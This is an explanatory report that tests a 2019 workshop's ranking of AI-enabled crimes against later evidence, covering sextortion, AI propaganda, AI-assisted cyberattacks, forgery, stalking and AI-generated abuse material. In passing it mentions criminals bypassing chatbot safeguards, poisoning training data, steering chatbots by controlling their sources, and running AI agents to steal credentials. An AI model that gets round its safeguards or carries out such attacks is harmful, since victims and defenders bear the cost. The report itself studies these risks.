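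Criminals seeking money may have less interest in disruption for its own sake. Ransomware gangs used to rely mainly on encrypting a victim's data and charging to unlock it. Europol finds that they are shifting towards stealing the data and threatening to publish it, which is a form of blackmail.

### Large-scale blackmail

A traditional blackmailer needs compromising evidence, and the crime is profitable only if the victim will pay more than the evidence cost to obtain. Delegates considered how AI could lower that cost. It could search emails, browser histories and social media posts for things people would want to hide, then write a separate threat to each person. If the data suggested a secret but didn't prove it, AI could fabricate the proof.

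Delegates rated the crime high for profit because threats are easy to send, so only a few need to succeed. They also thought it would be hard to defeat, because victims who go to the police risk the exposure they are trying to avoid. They rated harm as average because the crime mainly affects individuals. They rated achievability relatively low because the criminal would need a lot of data and have to combine several AI techniques.

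The organisers mentioned a cruder version, already common in 2019, in which scammers emailed people at random and falsely claimed to have compromising video of them. This is a type of sextortion, which means threatening to expose sexual images of someone unless they meet a demand.

Sextortion has since grown into a major crime against children, mostly without the AI the delegates had in mind. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by the US child-protection non-profit Thorn, analyses reports sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between 2020 and August 2023. In the final year of that period, the centre received an average of 812 sextortion reports a week, of which at least 556 involved, or probably involved, demands for money. Most victims in the financial cases were teenage boys.

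Only 31% of the reports explain how the blackmailer obtained the images. Of those, 82% showed signs that the child had exchanged images with the blackmailer, who was probably often posing as another young person. Another 11% involved fake or inauthentic images.

In most of the cases behind the 11%, the blackmailer used a picture of someone else and threatened to claim that it showed the child, so the figure gives less support to the prediction about fabricated evidence than it first seems to. The rest included both AI fakes and ordinary photo editing. The 11% amounts to only about 3% of all the sextortion reports, although some of the reports that give no explanation may also have involved fakes. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the 11% as fabricated imagery "of the child", which is not what Thorn found in most cases.

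The share involving AI may well be higher now, since the data end in August 2023. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that "nudify" tools, which digitally undress a person in a photograph, are often used in the sexual extortion of young people. But Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts on how common AI-enabled extortion is.

The delegates wrongly assumed that blackmailers would need the elaborate version of the crime to reach a large number of people, though they may have been right that this version would be difficult. Criminals persuaded victims to send the material themselves, so there was no need to search through data for secrets. They also reused the same threats, sometimes word for word, with different children.

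The average rating for harm looks too low as well. Thorn estimates that there were at least 28,000 financial sextortion cases a year, so a crime against individuals can still affect many people. Few reports describe the effects on the victim, but of those, 17.5% mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The view that shame and fear make the crime hard to stop has better support. Some blackmailers told children that they would go to prison for sending the images, which could discourage the children from asking for help. Thorn generally advises victims not to pay, to block the blackmailer, and to report the threat to both the platform and the national centre. Online platforms can also identify cases themselves, so prevention doesn't depend entirely on victims coming forward. Detection becomes harder when blackmailers move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.

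### AI-authored fake news

Fake news here means propaganda that comes from a trusted source or appears to. People can write it by hand, but with AI a propagandist could produce many versions of a story that seem to come from independent outlets, and adapt each to its reader. Enough of this material could also draw attention away from real news.

Delegates rated fake news above average for harm, achievability and difficulty of defeat. They rated it below average for profit because it is hard to turn into money, except perhaps by manipulating markets, and because its wider effects are uncertain.

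OpenAI's GPT-2 was the text generator in the news during the workshop. Far better systems are now available to anyone for free, so there is little doubt about achievability. The more doubtful premise is that easily produced propaganda will do a lot of harm by influencing events such as elections.

AI-written propaganda can change what people say they believe. In one experiment summarised by Bengio and colleagues, with 8,221 participants, AI-written political propaganda raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI-written messages about policy issues shifted opinion by 9 points and human-written ones by 8.

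These results suggest that AI propaganda can be as persuasive as human propaganda, but not that it is much more persuasive. Its main advantage is that it's cheaper to produce. The overall savings may be modest, though, because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it.

The benefit of personalisation is also uncertain. Some studies find that adapting a message to its reader adds about 3 percentage points to its effect, while others find little or no difference. Larger models do seem more persuasive, and one study estimates a gain of about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

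There is much less evidence of an effect outside experiments. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their systems found little evidence that people shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That could be an undercount, since AI-written text is hard to recognise. In one study, people who had a five-minute conversation with an AI model mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

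None of this shows that AI-written propaganda changes votes. The experiments measured whether people agreed with a statement after seeing a message, usually without the competing messages they would see during a campaign. A small effect could still matter in a close election, but it would be very hard to separate from everything else that influences voters. The delegates' above-average rating for harm is therefore plausible but unproven.

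Their rating for difficulty of defeat has held up better. The organisers thought education had been the most successful response so far, citing Finland as an example, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that education or AI literacy protects people from manipulation by AI. People who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived, and labelling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective at reducing its influence.

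### The five crimes compared

The table summarises the delegates' ratings in 2019.

| Crime | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Slightly above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower than its other ratings | High |
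| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Relatively low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

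## The medium and low tiers, and crimes missing from the list

The other fourteen crimes each had a weakness that kept them out of the high tier. Medium-tier crimes usually fell short because of doubt about whether criminals could carry them out or get past the defences against them. Most low-tier crimes seemed too small in scale to cause much concern. The table gives the main reported reason for each placing.

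| Tier | Crime | What it involves | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Military robots | Criminals or terrorists get hold of autonomous battlefield robots | Potentially very harmful, but military secrecy made the ratings speculative |
| Medium | Snake oil | Fraudsters sell bogus services as AI | Very easy and lucrative, but education and careful checks should stop it |
| Medium | Data poisoning | Someone corrupts the data from which an AI system learns | Harmful and profitable, but trusted data is hard to change and many people check it |
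| Medium | Learning-based cyberattacks | AI finds weaknesses in many systems and attacks them together | Harmful and profitable, but delegates weren't sure it was achievable |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | Drones attack under the control of onboard AI | Very harmful, but physical barriers often give protection |
| Medium | Online eviction | Attackers cut people off from essential online services | Unlikely to make money except as part of another crime |
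| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Criminals fool systems that check identity or track suspects | Mostly helps with relatively small crimes |
| Medium | Market bombing | Traders deliberately damage a competitor, currency or economy | Very harmful, but markets are hard to simulate and large-scale trading is expensive |
| Low | Bias exploitation | People game search or recommendation algorithms | Already widespread and often legal |
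| Low | Burglar bots | Small robots enter a home to steal keys or open doors | Local, small-scale and easy to block |
| Low | Evading AI detection | Criminals hide evidence from AI used by police or security services | Poorly defined, and delegates weren't persuaded it was achievable |
| Low | AI-authored fake reviews | AI writes false reviews to attract or drive away customers | Each campaign does little harm and earns little |
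| Low | AI-assisted stalking | A stalker uses AI to monitor someone's location and activity | Targets one person, with no real scope for scale |
| Low | Forgery | Someone sells AI-made art or music under a false name | AI had limited abilities, and the art world has long experience of forgers |

### Snake oil and burglar bots

Selling a bogus AI product, or "snake oil", takes almost no technical skill because the product doesn't have to work. It can also be profitable, as con men have sold worthless technology to governments and armies before. The authors kept it out of the high tier because they expected buyers to learn to check what they were buying. However, they also cite a less reassuring 2016 article in The Atlantic about why Iraq was still using fake bomb detectors.

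Criminals have since fallen for AI snake oil themselves. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied cybercrime forums, where sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly adapted for crime. The self-described developers of one product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Many users found such tools unhelpful, and discussion of them has declined since early 2024.

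Those buyers did learn, as the delegates' reasoning predicts. But in 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams on the forums, often by people pretending to resell access to the AI model Claude. Even if education ends the market for one bogus product, fraudsters can move on to another.

Burglar bots are feasible because a robot that only has to get through a letterbox or cat flap and fetch keys is easier to build than a more versatile one. But it can help burgle only one home at a time, and a cage behind the letterbox will stop it. Better robots wouldn't change their ranking much, because low harm and profit limit a crime's severity score even if the crime becomes easier to commit.

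### AI in real cyberattacks

In 2019, most cyberattacks were either sophisticated and tailored to one target, or crude and automated. Delegates considered whether AI could launch tailored attacks on many systems at once.

Attackers now use AI in real intrusions. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected. The number rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025, and there were 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. In the 2024 cases AI only assisted human attackers, but in 79 of the 2026 cases it carried out attack tasks partly or wholly on its own.

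The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from greater interest in AI. It grades the use of AI as "confirmed" in 146 cases, and only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

Some recent cases resemble what the delegates imagined:

- The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to steal login details for money.
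- Microsoft linked an AI tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The attacker reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).
- India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of attacks that abuse trusted business processes to trigger payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covers the warning.
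- Google blamed Russian-speaking hackers for what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces.

People evidently disagree about what "fully automated" means, since *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 25 attacks that AI ran on its own. Anthropic, which develops Claude, claims more broadly that AI lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026).

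Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, found much less change among ordinary cybercriminals. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI, and found almost 98,000 threads from between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these by hand, and later added data up to 10 July 2026.

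AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already program. Novices gained little, partly because they could already get ready-made attack scripts from other criminals. The researchers found no credible accounts of anyone using AI to discover new security flaws. Chatbots' safeguards also hindered forum members, who complained after late 2024 that methods for bypassing the safeguards usually worked for no more than a week. Many members adopted Claude in 2026, overwhelmingly for ordinary programming.

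The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* sums up the advice to industry as "don't panic yet". The researchers see a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems. The Binance theft, in which hackers hijacked one of the company's AI tools, fits that warning.

The forum study and the reported attacks mostly cover different people. Anyone can join the forums, so the study leaves out closed groups and state-backed hackers. Successful criminals may also keep their methods private. Hughes and colleagues reply that large gains would probably have produced a market in AI-based tools and guides, but they found no such market. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

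This is good evidence about ordinary cybercriminals up to July 2026, but the four cases above became public later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an earlier exception to the finding about novices, a beginner who breached 14 companies with AI agents but made serious mistakes. The National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026), a UK police assessment, is more cautious about AI-generated malware and describes only incremental improvements.

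The delegates' doubt about achievability no longer holds for capable attackers, even if most cybercriminals still gain little. Delegates already considered these attacks harmful and profitable, so a higher achievability rating could move them into the high tier, depending on how hard they are to defeat. Noisy attacks are easier to detect, but defenders have little time to respond to one that takes 13 minutes.

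### Where criminals have adopted AI

In early 2025, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a more worrying assessment. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) found that criminals were at an early stage of using AI but that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially. The evidence was strongest for financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams.

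None of these requires advanced hacking, so the report is largely compatible with the forum study. It is based on four months of research, including interviews with government, industry and police, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Such interviews are better evidence of what police and companies are encountering than of how much crime has grown. The report called for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency to collect data from police forces across the UK on how criminals use AI.

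On the forums, AI has had some of its clearest effects on bias exploitation, a low-tier crime that includes pushing websites up Google's rankings. Forum members use AI to fill these sites with text and earn money from advertising. Some are also trying to influence chatbots. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used to answer questions on a niche topic, though this hadn't yet brought in visitors.

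The University of Edinburgh also reports success in using AI to hide patterns that security teams look for. This is similar to evading AI detection, which delegates doubted was achievable, although their entry on it mainly covered hiding evidence from investigators.

These crimes don't belong in a higher tier just because they are common. Hughes and colleagues describe small AI-based schemes that often make only a few hundred dollars a week, and forum members complain that Google's AI summaries are drawing visitors away from their sites. Manipulating chatbots could become more harmful as more people rely on them for answers.

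### Why forgery came last

Forgery ranked last for both its harm and its chances of success. The authors thought AI could produce digital images in the broad style of great painters, but considered this very different from making a physical object that would satisfy a gallery or auction house.

The limit on digital imitation no longer applies. The National Crime Agency describes AI-generated images as increasingly realistic and indistinguishable from real ones. The physical obstacle still applies to paintings, because an image generator doesn't produce an old canvas or aged paint. That obstacle never applied to recorded music, which the entry also covers.

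AI may also help forgers with paperwork. The National Crime Agency reports that criminals have used AI-generated documents to get around identity checks, which helps with fraud, money laundering and organised immigration crime. The same methods could plausibly produce a false ownership history for a painting. The ranking has no separate entry for fake identity documents. The closest is tricking face recognition, which includes passport photos altered so that several people can use them.

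Even with better technology, forgery would probably stay in the low tier, because delegates thought it would do little harm.

### Stalking and the argument about scale

The stalking entry covers the use of AI to follow someone through social media or their devices, as well as related crimes in abusive relationships. Delegates rated its harm low, although the authors acknowledge that these crimes can be extremely damaging. Their argument has four steps:

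1. A harm rating should reflect the total damage to society, not only the damage to each victim.
2. Each stalker focuses on one person.
3. AI gives a stalker no meaningful way to target many people.
4. The total harm is therefore low compared with that of crimes that can reach thousands of victims.

The authors don't state the first step. The conclusion also depends on the doubtful assumption that AI won't greatly increase the number of stalkers. A developer has to build a tracking app only once, and if 10,000 people each use it against a partner, it has as many victims as a fraudster who deceives 10,000 people. The authors link the entry to a 2019 news story about a Saudi app that let men track women.

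Cheap AI tools won't necessarily create many new stalkers, because if motive matters more than technical ability, most people who want to stalk someone may already be doing so. But AI could make stalkers more effective, which would increase the harm to each victim even if the number of victims didn't rise.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one crime. A single case of stalking has one main victim, while a phishing campaign can have thousands. If delegates had compared all stalking with all phishing, the difference in harm might have been much smaller, because severe harm to individuals adds up. One person's years of fear or violence can outweigh small financial losses to hundreds of people.

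The delegates had a reason to focus on scale, since automation is one of the main things AI adds to crime. But the authors recognise that this focus shaped the results. They say delegates typically rated severe harm to one person below harm to large groups or society, even when the wider harm was possibly smaller or poorly defined. They also accept that some of the delegates' concerns might prove temporary.

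### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

No entry in the ranking mentions sexual deepfakes of adults or AI-generated child sexual abuse material, though the authors' briefing lists "revenge or sexual gratification" among the motives for crime.

The omission of child abuse material is easier to understand. In *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025) searched for research published between January 2010 and March 2024. They found 33 empirical studies of AI and child sexual abuse, all about prevention or detection rather than how offenders use AI. They say reports of such offending had only recently begun to emerge, with US cases dating from early 2023. Sexual deepfakes of adults were easier to foresee. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that people were already misusing face-swapping tools to make explicit content before modern image generators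 appeared in 2021 and 2022.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is now prominent in police assessments. The National Crime Agency reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe. It also confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports that year, 7% more than in 2024, and photorealistic AI images contributed to the increase. These figures cover only what the charity finds, so they don't measure how much material exists.

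Europol describes a subscription service for AI-generated abuse material with customers in 29 countries and a community of about 1,500 members. Danish police arrested its administrator in 2024. In a coordinated action in 2025, police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests.

Less is known about adults. The National Crime Agency says online sexual offenders also target non-consenting adults, but it doesn't count deepfakes of them. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 forum advertisement offering fake nude images of "any girl" for $1 each. In early 2026, users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, made non-consensual sexual images of real people, which led to calls to ban the platform.

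These crimes show the weakness in the argument about stalking. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate may have only one victim, but every other pupil can use the same tool. In a US survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17, cited by Wolbers and colleagues, 11% knew of cases of peers using AI to make sexual images of other minors. Several children may have known about the same case, so this isn't the share who had made such images. But it suggests that the problem extends well beyond committed offenders on the dark web.

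The harm from blackmail with a fabricated image doesn't depend on anyone believing the image is real. In *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, Lawal and Jones summarise a March 2025 workshop that discussed such blackmail using images of children. They write that the emotional and reputational harm is equally acute whether or not a computer generated the image. They also describe a study of 3,512 AI-generated images from one dark web forum, which found that 90% were realistic enough to fall under the same law as real abuse images.

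Even material that doesn't show an identifiable child can cause harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain that offenders may train image generators on pictures of real abuse, and that realistic fakes make it harder for police to find children who need help. They also argue that such material could lead more people to offend. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it because research on offenders is lacking.

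The ranking's impersonation entry could cover some of these crimes. A sexual deepfake shows a real person doing something they didn't do, and the entry includes damage to reputations. But the delegates' examples all involve deceiving someone to get money, gain access or influence public opinion. An image of an invented child doesn't impersonate anyone, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it's fake.

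The defences differ too. Public distrust of recordings, which the authors saw as a defence against impersonation, would do little to help someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude. Restrictions on the tools are more useful here. Hughes and colleagues see the market for paid services as a sign that safeguards had stopped many untrained people from making these images themselves. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that nobody can centrally restrict a model once people have downloaded it. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which Lawal and Jones discuss, therefore also targets the use of AI models optimised to create child abuse material.
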